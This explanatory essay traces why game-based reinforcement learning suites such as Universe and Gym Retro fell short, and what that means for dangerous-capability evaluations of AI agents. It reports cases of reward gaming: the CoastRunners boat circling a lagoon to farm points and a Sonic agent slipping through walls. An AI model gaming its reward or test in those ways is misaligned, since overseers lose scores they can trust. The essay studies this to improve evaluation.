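# Why broad environment suites underdelivered and what that means for agentic safety evaluations

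## What environment suites are and what was expected of them

An environment suite is a collection of programs, often games, in which a software agent can act through one common interface. AI researchers built several large suites between 2013 and 2018 to train agents on many different tasks and to measure how general the agents' abilities were. AI companies and outside evaluators now use similar suites of computer tasks to test whether a language model could, say, carry out a cyberattack, and the results inform decisions about release. The history of the older suites is some guide to what evaluators can learn from the newer ones.

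### How an agent learns a game

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical signal. In the video game Space Invaders, for example, the player slides a cannon along the bottom of the screen and shoots at rows of descending aliens. The game program is the environment. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) connected the Atari 2600 version to learning programs. At each step the agent receives an observation, which is a screen image 160 pixels wide and 210 high. It responds with one of 18 actions, because the joystick has nine positions and the button can be pressed or not. The numerical signal, called the reward, is the change in the score since the previous step. An episode runs from the reset to the end of the game.

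Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, give the formal version. An environment consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule $p(s' \mid s, a)$ for the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a function that assigns a reward to each such step. The agent follows a policy $\pi$, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of an action is the sum of the rewards the agent can expect after taking it, with later rewards counting for less:

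$$q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,i-1} R_{t+i} \;\middle|\; S_t = s,\ A_t = a\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. When $\gamma$ is 0.99, a point earned on the hundredth step counts about 37% as much as a point earned on the first.

Many algorithms keep an estimate of these values and correct it after every step. Suppose the estimate for firing is 10 points, the shot earns 10, and the best action in the following state has an estimate of 20. The algorithm calculates a new value for firing, 10 + 0.99 × 20 = 29.8, and moves its old estimate part of the way there. DeepMind's Deep Q-Networks (DQN) algorithm made such corrections to a neural network that took the screen as input. According to Machado and colleagues, it was the first algorithm to reach human-level play on a large fraction of Atari games.

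The rewards in this procedure come only from Space Invaders, and an agent can collect all of them with habits that are useless in Pac-Man. Training on a single game this way therefore does not particularly encourage transfer, in which experience on some tasks makes an agent better at a new task or faster at learning it.

### The platforms and their stated aims

The Arcade Learning Environment, whose journal version appeared in 2013, offered several dozen Atari games through the interface above. Its builders wanted methods with "general competency", able to learn many games without being tailored to any of them. They chose Atari games because they were varied, interesting to people, and made by outside companies with no stake in the experiment. They also proposed testing methods on games that hadn't been used for tuning, and tuned their own methods on five games before running them on 50 others.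 One method, which tried to pick out objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the five and far worse on the 50, a weakness that held-out tasks should expose. The agents still learned each of the 50 games from scratch, over 5,000 episodes, so the split tested whether a method was general without testing whether an agent could use what it had learned in one game to play another.

The General Video Game AI competition followed in 2014. Its organisers had watched an earlier car-racing contest in which the entries became faster over five years mainly because entrants built in more knowledge of that one game. *General Video Game AI* (Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues, 2018) explains that, to prevent this, the organisers designed new games for every event and had entrants submit agents without knowing which games would decide the ranking. A simple text language for describing games made this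 practical. The collection grew from about 80 games in 2016 to 120 single-player and 60 two-player games two years later. In the main track, agents did not have to learn beforehand. They received a simulator of the game, in which they could try out actions, and had 40 milliseconds to choose each move.

OpenAI, then a young non-profit laboratory, was more ambitious. In June 2016 it announced a "living metric" of how well an agent achieves its user's goals across a wide range of environments, and a plan to train one agent to solve a wide variety of games (OpenAI, 2016). Universe, released that December, wrapped existing software so that an agent saw the screen and sent keystrokes and mouse movements, as a person would, without needing access to the program's source code. OpenAI described it as a platform for "measuring and training an AI's general intelligence". The first release contained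 over 1,000 environments, including Atari games, browser games and small web tasks such as filling in forms. Only a few hundred had a reward signal. In the rest, an agent could observe and act, but there was no score for it to learn from or for researchers to report, so for most purposes the suite was much smaller than 1,000 environments.

OpenAI later retired Universe in favour of Gym Retro, a library of console games running on emulators. The full release in May 2018 took the company's public collection from about 100 games to over 1,000. By then OpenAI had a narrower and more precise aim, which *Gym Retro* (2018) described as studying the ability to generalise between games that share concepts but differ in appearance. A companion benchmark on the Sonic the Hedgehog games, *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018), started with the easier problem of new levels within familiar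 games. It limited practice on each test level to one million timesteps, about 18 hours of play, because an agent with unlimited time would not need to transfer what it learned in training.

### The hope that variety would force general skill

Greg Brockman, a cofounder of OpenAI, said in MIT Technology Review's *New Tool Lets AI Learn to Do Almost Anything on a Computer* (2016) that Universe would succeed if its tasks were so varied that an agent that did well across them "has to have learned something general". His colleague Ilya Sutskever expected the main product to be general-purpose algorithms that would also be useful in robotics and language processing. In the launch announcement, which bit-tech's *OpenAI launches Universe training platform* (2016) quotes at length, OpenAI said the obstacle was that agents start every task from nothing, "twitch randomly through tens of millions of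 trials", and carry none of that experience to the next task. It expected agents to gain knowledge of the world and reusable strategies from a wide range of tasks.

International Business Times' *Elon Musk's OpenAI unveils new virtual playground to train computers* reported that OpenAI modelled Universe on ImageNet, a large database of labelled photographs that researchers had used to train and compare image-recognition systems. In *Issue 19* of a newsletter written from inside OpenAI, Clark (2016) called environments and computing power, rather than static data, the new strategic battleground of AI.

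Brockman's inference holds only if the tasks share something worth learning and an agent cannot score well by learning each of them separately. The Atari suite met neither condition well. Nichol and colleagues pointed out that its games differ so much that large gains from transfer may not be possible, and DQN did well across the suite by training a new network for each game. Emma Brunskill, a reinforcement-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, raised a separate doubt when Universe appeared. Learning by trial and error takes many errors, which are acceptable in a game but could harm students in a classroom. "I don't want to have a million students not learn fractions," she said.

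Researchers still hoped that more varied training tasks would produce more general agents after the platforms fell out of use. DeepMind (2021) again attributed its agents' narrowness to a shortage of distinct training tasks, and used a program to generate billions of them. OpenAI's later agent for operating a computer grew out of the web tasks in Universe, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's latest agent brings its long-standing 2017 vision for advanced AI capabilities*, but its developers now start from a large pretrained model instead of training one from scratch.

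### Training ground and measuring instrument

Universe was for "measuring and training", and the two uses should be judged by different standards. A suite is good for training if agents learn skills there that they can use elsewhere, and good for measurement if its scores are accurate, even when they are low. A suite on which every agent fails to transfer anything may therefore be a poor place to train but an excellent way to detect the lack of transfer.

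The General Video Game AI competition came close to that case. The deciding games were secret, so entrants could not prepare for them specifically. *General Video Game AI* (Perez-Liebana, Samothrakis and colleagues, 2016), a short paper written after two editions, reports that the winners won only about half their games on average, so the test could still register improvement. Yet hardly anyone used the platform for learning. The 2018 learning track drew two entries, both from one group.

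By contrast, the Arcade Learning Environment was productive for developing learning algorithms, such as DQN and its many successors, but as a measure it had faults that went uncorrected for years. The original version contained no randomness, so an agent could reach a high score by memorising a sequence of button presses while ignoring the screen. In some games, an agent could also circle indefinitely through small rewards and ignore what a human player would take to be the point. Machado and colleagues, who included three of the platform's four creators, warned that score alone does not necessarily indicate progress in AI, and they added a small amount of randomness to the controls to defeat memorisation.

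Using the same tasks for training and testing also causes problems. Nichol and colleagues complained that their field tended to "train on the test set", meaning that researchers reported an agent's final score on the same games it had trained on. Such a score may accurately reflect what the agent learned on those games, but it doesn't measure how well that learning transfers to new ones.

### Validity, coverage and elicitation

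Construct validity is the degree to which a suite's score measures the ability its users take it to measure. AI researchers borrowed the term from psychologists, who have long asked this question about their own tests. It matters most for abilities that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or general skill. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

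Coverage is the share of the relevant abilities and situations that a suite's tasks represent. Psychologists call it content validity, and *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes the usual failure as testing only the part of an ability that is easy to measure. A large number of tasks does not guarantee coverage. The Arcade Learning Environment drew its 50 test games at random from 123 eligible titles, so they represent Atari games of a certain prominence but not tasks in general. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses $\mathcal{K}_{relevant}$ for the capabilities and behaviours that matter in a given setting and $\mathcal{K}_{assessed}$ for those that evaluators have adequately characterised. Adding a thousand similar games to a suite may not narrow the gap between the two sets.

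Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts performance outside the test. A test with narrow coverage may still predict well if the abilities it omits rise and fall with the one it contains, but evaluators can find that out only by comparing scores with results outside the test. Bean and colleagues give the AIME, an American mathematics exam that students take without calculators, as an example of a test that predicts poorly. It uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

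Elicitation is the effort evaluators put into getting a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, further training and computing budget. Game researchers had a related problem when some tuned an algorithm's settings separately for each Atari game, which made the algorithm look more general than it was. In safety testing the greater worry is too little effort, because a model that fails may lack the ability or may only lack the right tools and instructions. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lists "prompt engineering, fine-tuning, and agentic tool usage" as ways to avoid underestimating a model. The reviewers gave it half marks on this point because it did not show that the effort would match what a real attacker might put in. Time also limits elicitation. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous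 Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Dangerous-capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could enable severe harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) set out the idea and distinguished it from the question of whether a model is inclined to use its abilities harmfully. Its list of nine capabilities explains why developers turned to agentic tasks, in which a model has to act over many steps. Cyber-offence, for instance, involves finding a flaw in a system, writing code to exploit it, making good decisions once inside and evading detection. Self-proliferation could include breaking out of a local machine, earning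 money and renting computers on which to run further systems. Written questions can test the knowledge involved, but not whether a model can complete all the steps. Evaluators therefore put the language model in a scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and act in steps, and give it a goal. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) credits developers' own scaling policies, Anthropic's first among them, with pioneering the practice. The parts correspond to those of Space Invaders: the computer is the environment, its text output is the observation, the model's commands are the actions, and a pass mark usually replaces the score.

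The evaluator compares the result with a capability threshold, the level at which an ability would make a particular threat more likely. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) says evaluators must agree on this level while designing the test, before there are results to argue over. A pass shows that the model can do at least that task. Failures are harder to interpret, and developers often need to draw a stronger conclusion from them, called a rule-out claim, that the model lacks the capability. The framework quoted above depends on such a claim, because the developer moves on to in-depth testing only if preliminary evaluations "cannot rule out proficiency in hazardous capabilities". If the tasks cover too little of the capability, or the elicitation is weak, the claim can be false even if every recorded score is correct.

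The four game and computer platforms gave researchers common problems, prompted new algorithms, and brought secret test games and separate training and test levels into a field that had often done without them. "Underdelivered" here means falling short of what the builders set out to achieve. The Arcade Learning Environment promised a test of general methods and largely provided one, despite the faults already described. Universe and Gym Retro were meant to help produce agents that could apply their experience to unfamiliar tasks, and that goal mostly went unmet. The reason matters for safety evaluation. If agents trained on a thousand games learned nothing general, that is a finding about training, and it has little bearing on dangerous-capability suites, which are not meant to teach models anything. If scores on a broad suite failed to show what agents could do beyond it, the same weakness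 may affect the tests that rule-out claims now rely on.

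## What the builders of Universe and Gym Retro say went wrong

People who worked on Universe have given two explanations for its poor results. In 2018 OpenAI blamed the platform, whose environments were slow, never paused and sometimes misreported the score. In 2025 Andrej Karpathy, who had worked on its web tasks, said the project came too early, because agents that started with no knowledge of the world almost never did anything that earned a reward.

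### How Universe connected an agent to a program

Universe ran each game or web page inside a Docker container, a package that holds a program together with the software it needs. For a browser game, the container opened the game in Chrome and clicked through its menus. It also ran a server for VNC, a common system for controlling a computer remotely. The server sent the agent 1,024-by-768-pixel images of the screen up to 60 times a second, and the agent sent back key presses, mouse movements and clicks. OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), the launch announcement, pointed out that the same setup would work equally well for a spreadsheet or a photo editor.

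VNC doesn't transmit rewards, so each container had a separate connection for rewards and control messages, such as which game to load. Researchers could read an Atari score from the game's memory, but the browser games stored their scores in too many different ways, so OpenAI trained a neural network to read the score off the screen. Only 100 of the 1,000 browser games in the first release had a reward function.

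### OpenAI's explanation in 2018

OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018), which introduced Gym Retro, explained Universe's poor results in one sentence. It said the environments ran asynchronously, could run only in real time, and were often unreliable because they detected the game's state from the screen. OpenAI did not explain how these faults hurt learning, but its technical documents give enough detail to work it out.

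*AndroidEnv* (Toyama, Hamel and colleagues, 2021) explains that most research environments run in lockstep, pausing after each observation until the agent has chosen an action. Universe's environments kept running while the agent chose. Over the public internet, a picture took about 110 milliseconds to reach the agent, the agent took 10 to choose an action, and the action took 30 to have an effect. By then, a game running at 60 frames a second had advanced nine frames. If the agent saw a ball level with its paddle, the ball had moved by the time the agent's action took effect, but the learning algorithm still credited the result to the picture the agent had seen. The delay also fluctuated, so the same picture and action could lead to different results, and the agent needed more examples to estimate an action's value.

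OpenAI came close to a controlled test of how delay affects learning. Its *universe starter agent* (2016), which was sample code, learned Pong through VNC in under two hours when the agent and the game ran close together in the cloud, but had difficulty when only the game was in the cloud. Long delays can therefore disrupt learning in a fast game, but asynchrony alone did not prevent it. The launch announcement reported that the sample agent scored +17 on a scale from −21 to 21, while people playing the same sped-up version scored −11.

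Universe ran in real time, which made training slow. An agent that acts on every fourth frame of a game running at 60 frames a second takes 15 actions a second. At that rate, the Sonic benchmark's million steps cover about 18 hours of play. An emulator can get through them much faster because it calculates the next frame as soon as it has the agent's action, whereas Universe would have taken the full 18 hours. Its browser games ran at five frames a second by default, so a million actions would have taken almost 56 hours.

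The only way to speed up training was to run more copies, each with its own container and browser. With 16 copies, the sample agent took about 12 hours, or about 192 hours of play, to reach the maximum score in the racing game Neon Race. If the other browser games with rewards were equally hard, learning all 100 one after another would take about 50 days on the same equipment. *Universe*'s builders wanted to train one agent on all of them together, and would have had to repeat that training for each new idea they tried. *Playing SNES in the Retro Learning Environment* (2016), which presented a competing platform, also said that VNC lowered the frame rate and lengthened training.

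Errors in reading the score from the screen corrupted the reward. Suppose the score is 1,200 and the network reads it as 7,200 for one frame, then reads it correctly. The agent receives 6,000 points for one action and loses 6,000 for the next, although neither action changed the score. The errors cancel in the total, but the algorithm still raises its estimate of the first action's value and lowers its estimate of the second's. If the misreading tends to happen when an explosion covers the score, the agent may learn to cause explosions. OpenAI had built its own network because standard text-recognition software struggled with unusual fonts, moving backgrounds and objects that passed in front of the number. According to OpenAI's 2018 account, detection was still unreliable.

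Gym Retro fixed all of this by going back to emulators. OpenAI says each game came with files that specified where its variables were stored in memory, how to calculate a reward from them and when an episode ended.

### When the score is right and the goal is wrong

An agent can also learn the wrong behavior when the platform reads the score perfectly. Sixteen days after the launch, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) described an agent trained in Universe on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people think the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress. OpenAI had assumed the score would reflect how well the agent raced and included the game in an internal benchmark of racing skill.

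The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly hit three targets just as they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, the agent scored 20% more on average than human players, without needing to finish the course.

DeepMind (2020) later described the points as a shaping reward, an extra payment for steps towards a goal. Such payments can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based". In that scheme, the designer gives every position $s$ a value $\Phi(s)$ and pays the agent

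$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for moving from $s$ to $s'$. A boat that returns to where it started gains nothing overall, because the payments on the way out and on the way back cancel. CoastRunners paid in full for every lap of the lagoon.

Neither of the insiders' explanations covers this case. The agent earned rewards often and learned very well, and the mistake was using the score to measure racing ability. Anyone who saw only the benchmark results would have concluded that the agent raced better than people. OpenAI suggested letting agents imitate human players, adding human feedback, or training on many similar games so that an agent would learn that the goal of a race is to finish. The last suggestion relied on the transfer that Universe was supposed to produce, and OpenAI warned that an agent could draw the wrong lesson from those games. Gym Retro's scores were more reliable, but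 an agent playing Sonic still learned to slip through the walls of a level to get further right and score more.

### Karpathy's explanation in 2025

In October 2025 Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that the field's focus on games had been a "misstep". His own Universe project was an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse, which he now considers "way too early". An agent that types and clicks at random finds rewards too rarely to learn from them. He said the networks also lacked the representational power they now get from language-model pretraining, in which a network learns to predict a vast amount of text before being trained to act.

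Suppose a web form requires five correct actions in a row, and a random action has a 1 in 100 chance of being correct at each step. An agent acting at random would succeed about once in 10 billion attempts. At 15 actions a second, it would take about 106 years on average to get its first reward. Until then, the learning algorithm has nothing to learn from, because if every reward is zero and every estimate starts at zero, every updated estimate is also zero.

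A platform a thousand times faster would cut the wait to 39 days, but adding two steps to the form would raise it again to about 1,500 years. Better first guesses help much more. If the agent can read the instruction and the button labels, and picks the right action half the time, one attempt in 32 succeeds. A network that starts from random settings cannot do this, because it has to learn what a button looks like and what "Submit" means from the same rare rewards.

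Issa Fulford, a current OpenAI developer who worked on ChatGPT agent, describes much the same requirement. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*, Fulford says the model "must be good enough to achieve a basic completion of tasks" before reinforcement learning starts.

### What the web tasks add

Researchers kept working on Karpathy's web tasks for years, so their results can be used to check his account. For *World of Bits*, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) asked crowdworkers to write questions and record themselves answering them on real websites, and stored copies of the pages so that the tasks would not change. The Universe release already included a simpler set of 80 artificial tasks, from clicking a particular button to replying to a message in a simulated email program. Agents trained to imitate people and then by reinforcement learning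 completed a range of the tasks, but still performed far worse than humans.

The problem of sparse rewards, which Karpathy described in hindsight, was already apparent at launch. In the launch announcement, OpenAI reported "difficult exploration problems" when it tried reinforcement learning on some browser tasks, and it had solved those tasks by training agents to copy recorded human behaviour. Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018) ran into the same obstacle in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces using Workflow-Guided Exploration*. In a task such as booking a flight, one mistake can ruin the whole sequence, so they used demonstrations to guide what the agent tried.

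Karpathy's claim that the language model has to come first is too strong for the small artificial tasks. *Learning to Navigate the Web* (2019) generated easier instructions for an agent to practise on, and the agent reached 100% success on several difficult tasks without any human demonstrations. *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers* (2022) combined reinforcement learning with records of people using computers. Its agent matched the average human score across an expanded version of the task set, with strong evidence that practice on some tasks helped with others. However, this agent received the text and structure of each page as well as the screen image, and its performance fell by 75% when it had only the image. This supports his point about representation, since much of the difficulty seems to have been in making sense of the page.

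### What became of the platforms

OpenAI had promised a transfer benchmark within weeks of Universe's launch, along with tools for adding new environments. The change log in OpenAI's *Universe* code library ends in February 2017, two months after the release. The Sonic transfer benchmark appeared sixteen months after the launch and ran on Gym Retro, Universe's replacement.

Gym Retro eventually moved to maintenance, with only bug fixes and minor updates expected. OpenAI archived it on May 29, 2026, so people can still read and copy the code but the repository is closed to changes. The web tasks had a successor in ChatGPT agent. Casey Chu, another of the agent's developers, told an interviewer that its computer-use part was codenamed "World of Bits 2".

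### Which remedy worked

Both explanations come from people who knew the project well and were speaking in hindsight. OpenAI gave its explanation when it announced a replacement that fixed every fault it named. Karpathy spoke almost nine years after the launch, when pretrained agents were already operating computers. The launch credits list him under the web tasks and communications but not the game-playing agents. Neither account includes a comparison of the same agent on the same tasks with and without the supposed cause. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who also worked on Gym Retro, seems to accept parts of both. According to a summary of his remarks in TeamDay's *John Schulman*, Universe was a sound idea that came perhaps a decade too early, the system was unwieldy, and agents trained jointly on many environments did not generalise.

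The explanations call for different remedies, so they can still be tested against later results. If the platform was the main problem, the same kind of agent should do well on fast, accurately scored games that pause for its actions. Gym Retro provided such games, yet agents in OpenAI's own contest still scored far below people on unseen Sonic levels. This suggests that the platform was not the only problem, although a contest on one series of games could not show what joint training on a thousand would have done.

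If Karpathy is right, a pretrained model should be able to learn even when its environments are slow. ChatGPT agent did, but OpenAI trained it on hundreds of thousands of virtual machines at once, and Chu guessed that the computing power had grown by something like 100,000 times since World of Bits. Its success could therefore be due to pretraining, scale, or both, and separating their effects would take experiments that change only one at a time.

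Slow environments are still a problem. *MintAct* (2026) reports that operations on a screen typically take seconds, much longer than the model needs to choose an action, and *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) calls interaction with the phone the main bottleneck in training. Both projects collect experience asynchronously, so fast machines don't have to wait for slow ones. Running environments in real time evidently makes training less efficient but doesn't prevent it, provided the agent succeeds often enough to learn.

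It can do more damage to a measurement. *Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) introduces 100 small games that can run live, slowed down or paused while the agent thinks. GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest current models, passed 9% of them live, 57% when the games ran 64 times slower and 75% when they paused. It passed 31% live when it could write code to watch the screen and act for it. These results do not explain Universe's failure, because current agents often take more than ten seconds to choose an action, while OpenAI's agents in Universe took a hundredth of a second. But an evaluator who saw only the 9% live score could not tell whether Astra lacked the skill, the time or the right tools.

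## Competitions on unseen games and levels

OpenAI and Karpathy were explaining their own project after it had disappointed them. Competitions provide evidence that depends less on one group's account. An organiser can keep the test games or levels secret, and many teams attempt the same problem, so a poor overall result is hard to blame on one team's method. But it is hard to tell from a ranking why an entry did well, because entries differ in several ways at once.

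Researchers ran four competitions on unseen games and levels between 2014 and 2021. Agents benefited from practice on similar levels, but the best fell well short of mastering the tests. In two of the four, a standard algorithm with carefully chosen settings came second.

### The Retro Contest

OpenAI ran the Retro Contest on Gym Retro from April 5 to June 5, 2018. It supplied levels from the Sonic games for training, and teams could also use any other games or data. OpenAI then tested each agent on unseen levels, with the Sonic benchmark's usual one million steps on each. According to OpenAI, 923 teams registered and 229 submitted solutions.

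During the contest, a leaderboard showed each team its score on five rough levels that OpenAI had made in a level editor. Teams submitted about 20 times each and could watch videos of their agents, so they had many chances to tune their agents to those levels. For the final ranking, OpenAI ran the top ten agents three times on each of 11 new levels made by skilled designers. The order changed only slightly, which suggests that the leading teams had not simply fitted their agents to the leaderboard levels.

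The winning team, Dharmaraja, scored 4,692 out of a theoretical maximum of 10,000. OpenAI's best baseline, joint PPO, scored 4,070. An agent earns 9,000 points for reaching the end of a level and up to 1,000 more for speed. Its score is the average over all its attempts during the million steps, so a slow learner scores poorly even if it plays well by the end.

### What practice on other levels added

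Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a learning algorithm that makes an action more likely when it turns out better than expected, and limits how much each update can change the policy. For joint PPO, Nichol and colleagues ran 188 copies of the games, spread over 47 training levels. All the copies used the same neural network, and each update averaged the corrections from all of them, so the network had to improve on all the levels together. This training took hundreds of millions of steps. On each test level, the researchers started with the trained network and let it keep learning for the permitted million steps.

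On 11 held-out levels from the original games, PPO averaged 1,489 when it started from scratch and 3,128 after joint training. The two procedures were otherwise identical, so the joint training must have caused the gain. Transfer within one series of games was therefore large.

Pretraining was also uneven in its effect. It raised PPO's score from 2,478 to 8,769 on the second act of Green Hill Zone, above the human average of 8,166, but lowered it from 2,134 to 1,445 on the third act of Star Light Zone. In both cases the agent had trained on the other two acts of the same zone, which have much the same scenery and objects in a different layout, so familiar scenery evidently did not guarantee a benefit.

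The gain also depended on the algorithm. Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, averaged 2,749 from scratch and 2,969 after joint training, a gain of 220 points. Joint training doubled PPO's score, but the best pretrained agent beat the best agent without pretraining by only about 14%.

Joint PPO struggled even on the levels it had trained on, so transfer was only part of the difficulty. Its average score on those levels was only 5,084 by the end of training. It scored over 9,800 on several of them, but 1,338 on the second act of Labyrinth Zone, where the player has to turn back and go left before continuing to the right. The agent earned points for moving right, and its reward didn't indicate when to turn back. After about 50 million steps of joint training, further improvement on the training levels no longer raised scores on the test levels.

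Four people practised for two hours on the training levels and then played each test level for an hour. They averaged 7,438, more than twice joint PPO's score after 18 hours of play per level. Nichol and colleagues measured the human average on the 11 held-out levels from the original games, so it is not directly comparable with Dharmaraja's 4,692 on the contest's custom levels. The custom levels were probably easier, since joint PPO and Rainbow both scored roughly 30% higher on them. If people would also have found them easier, the gap between the two scores understates the human lead.

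### What tuning added

The second-place team, called mistake, used no pretraining. Peng Xu and Qiaoling Zhong, two graduate students in Beijing, started from OpenAI's Rainbow code. They changed how many future steps the algorithm counts in each correction, added a layer to the network, and more frequently refreshed the copy of the network that supplies the value estimates for the corrections. These three changes raised Rainbow's score from 3,498 to 4,446.

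| Agent | Pretrained on other levels | Score on the 11 final levels |
|---|---|---|
| Dharmaraja (first) | Yes | 4,692 |
| mistake (second) | No | 4,446 |
| aborg (third) | Yes | 4,430 |
| OpenAI's joint PPO | Yes | 4,070 |
| OpenAI's joint Rainbow | Yes | 3,843 |
| OpenAI's Rainbow | No | 3,498 |

The team's changes added 948 points to Rainbow's score, while OpenAI's joint training added 345. With the better settings, Rainbow beat pretrained PPO by 376 points, though the baseline Rainbow had lost to it by 572. Someone who compared only the baselines might have concluded that an agent needed pretraining to do well. Safety evaluators would call the gap between Rainbow's two scores a difference in elicitation.

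The winners had both advantages. Dharmaraja started from joint PPO, gave the agent colour images and more button combinations, and rewarded it for reaching screens it had not seen before. Alexandre Borghi, who competed alone as aborg, also extended joint PPO and added training levels from Sonic games for two other consoles. Borghi used the widest variety of training games among the top three but finished 16 points behind the mistake team. The extra games may still have helped, but Borghi also changed the network and its settings, so the effect of the games cannot be isolated.

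OpenAI was pleased that several leading teams had used transfer and surprised that others had done so well by adjusting its baselines. It announced plans for another round and hoped that less conventional methods would succeed there.

### Planning with a perfect simulator

The Retro Contest used games from only one series. The General Video Game AI competition had much more variety, but agents in its main track could plan with a simulator, called a forward model, instead of learning. An agent did not know the rules, but it could simulate walking into an unfamiliar object and rule out the move if doing so lost the game. According to *Analyzing the Robustness of General Video Game Playing Agents*, by Pérez-Liébana, Samothrakis and colleagues, almost all successful agents simulated hundreds or thousands of states before each move.

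Even with this help, the best agents rarely won more than about half their competition games. Perez-Liebana and colleagues report that variants of two common search methods struggled to win more than 25% across the whole single-player collection. One, Monte Carlo tree search, simulates many possible continuations and spends more time on those that look most promising. The other, rolling-horizon evolution, makes random changes to a set of action sequences and keeps the ones that lead to better outcomes.

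The variety of the games seems to have been a bigger obstacle than the limit of 40 milliseconds per move. In a study summarised in the survey, Mark Nelson gave Monte Carlo tree search up to 30 times as long. Its results improved only marginally, mainly because it lost less often, and it did not win many more games. The survey also describes dozens of refinements to the search methods, most of which helped in some games but made no difference or did harm in others.

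That explains why the winners were often portfolios, programs that contain several algorithms and choose between them. Portfolios won five of the eight single-player planning events, and one portfolio, YOLOBOT, won four of those five. At the start of a game, YOLOBOT applied the same action several times to the same simulated state. If the outcome was always the same, it searched for an exact sequence of moves to reach its target. If the outcome varied, a fixed plan could fail, so YOLOBOT used Monte Carlo tree search, which averages over many simulated outcomes.

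YOLOBOT succeeded on secret games, but much of its generality came from its developers, who anticipated two broad kinds of game and supplied a suitable method for each. A high win rate therefore showed that the program could handle many of the competition's games, but not that it had a single general skill.

### Learning without the simulator

The competition's learning track removed the forward model and made agents learn from play. Liu's *Learning in GVGAI* (General Video Game AI) describes the 2017 and 2018 editions. In 2017, agents had five minutes to learn each of ten games from three levels, and then played two secret levels. There were four entries. The winner, a simple value-learning program, earned 184 ranking points. The organisers' random agent, which learned nothing, came second with 178.

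YOLOBOT also entered, using a hand-written rule because it could no longer run its tree search. It finished last, behind the random agent. Its developers blamed a faulty model of what happens when objects collide, something the simulator had previously computed. Success at planning in unfamiliar games evidently did not carry over to learning them.

Five minutes was very little time, and for 2018 the organisers relaxed the rules. They published three games in advance, with two levels of each, and let teams train for as long as they liked. Only the three test levels of each game remained secret. The organisers also ran some standard learning agents of their own, along with OLETS, a planning agent that could still use the forward model. These are some of the scores for the first game, a version of Space Invaders in which the player can move and shoot in four directions:

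| Agent | First secret level | Second secret level | Third secret level |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 61.5 | −1 | 0.3 |
| A2C, another standard learning agent | 8.1 | −1 | −2 |
| Winning entry | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Random agent | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| OLETS, with the forward model | 41.7 | 48.6 | 3.1 |

DQN scored 61.5 on the first secret level, beating even the planning agent, but Liu explains that this level closely resembled one of the two training levels. On the other two secret levels, DQN was no better than the random agent. It had apparently learned to play one layout and could tolerate small changes to it.

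DQN did very well on the first of the three levels and failed on the other two, so its average of 20.3 gives the false impression of a moderately good player. If the organisers had chosen three levels like the first, they would have concluded that DQN had learned the game. Keeping the levels secret prevented teams from training on them, but it did not ensure that they differed from the training levels.

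The other two games provided less evidence about generalisation. Every learning agent scored zero on all three levels of the second game, a puzzle, and OLETS scored on only one. The agents' zeros could mean that they failed to generalise or that they never learned the puzzle. DQN could not play the third game because the screen changed size between levels and its network required a fixed size.

The track had only two entries in 2018, so it hardly tested what the field could do. Balla, Lucas and Perez-Liebana (2020) later did a more systematic study, *Evaluating Generalisation in General Video Game Playing*. They noted that even the best entries had not outperformed random play on the secret levels. They trained versions of A2C on one or two levels of four games, for up to 50 million frames, and found that the choice of levels mattered.

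In their version of Zelda, for instance, the second level introduces three types of enemy together. Agents trained on the first two levels learned poorly and never won, while agents trained on the first and fourth levels, which introduce the enemies more gradually, learned to complete levels consistently. In Missile Command, the first two levels contain only red missiles, so an agent trained on them has never encountered the faster blue missiles in later levels. Some of the failures in the competition may therefore have been due to an unfortunate choice of training levels, and the rankings could not have shown this.

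### Small changes that reversed the rankings

The planning agents had not seen the competition's games in advance, but their programmers knew how the game engine worked. Pérez-Liébana and colleagues tested how much the agents relied on that knowledge. They ran each of six agents, including four winners from 2014 and 2015, 500 times on each of four games. OLETS came first, and a basic tree-search agent from the organisers' sample code tied for fourth.

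The researchers then altered the engine to replace an agent's chosen action with a random one a quarter of the time, in both the game and the simulator. The sample agent's win rate fell only from 82% to 75%, and it rose to first place, while OLETS fell from 89% to 50% and dropped to last. In another test, the researchers reduced the value of rewards further ahead in the simulation. The win rate of YBCRIBER, the winner of a 2015 event, fell from 89% to 56%.

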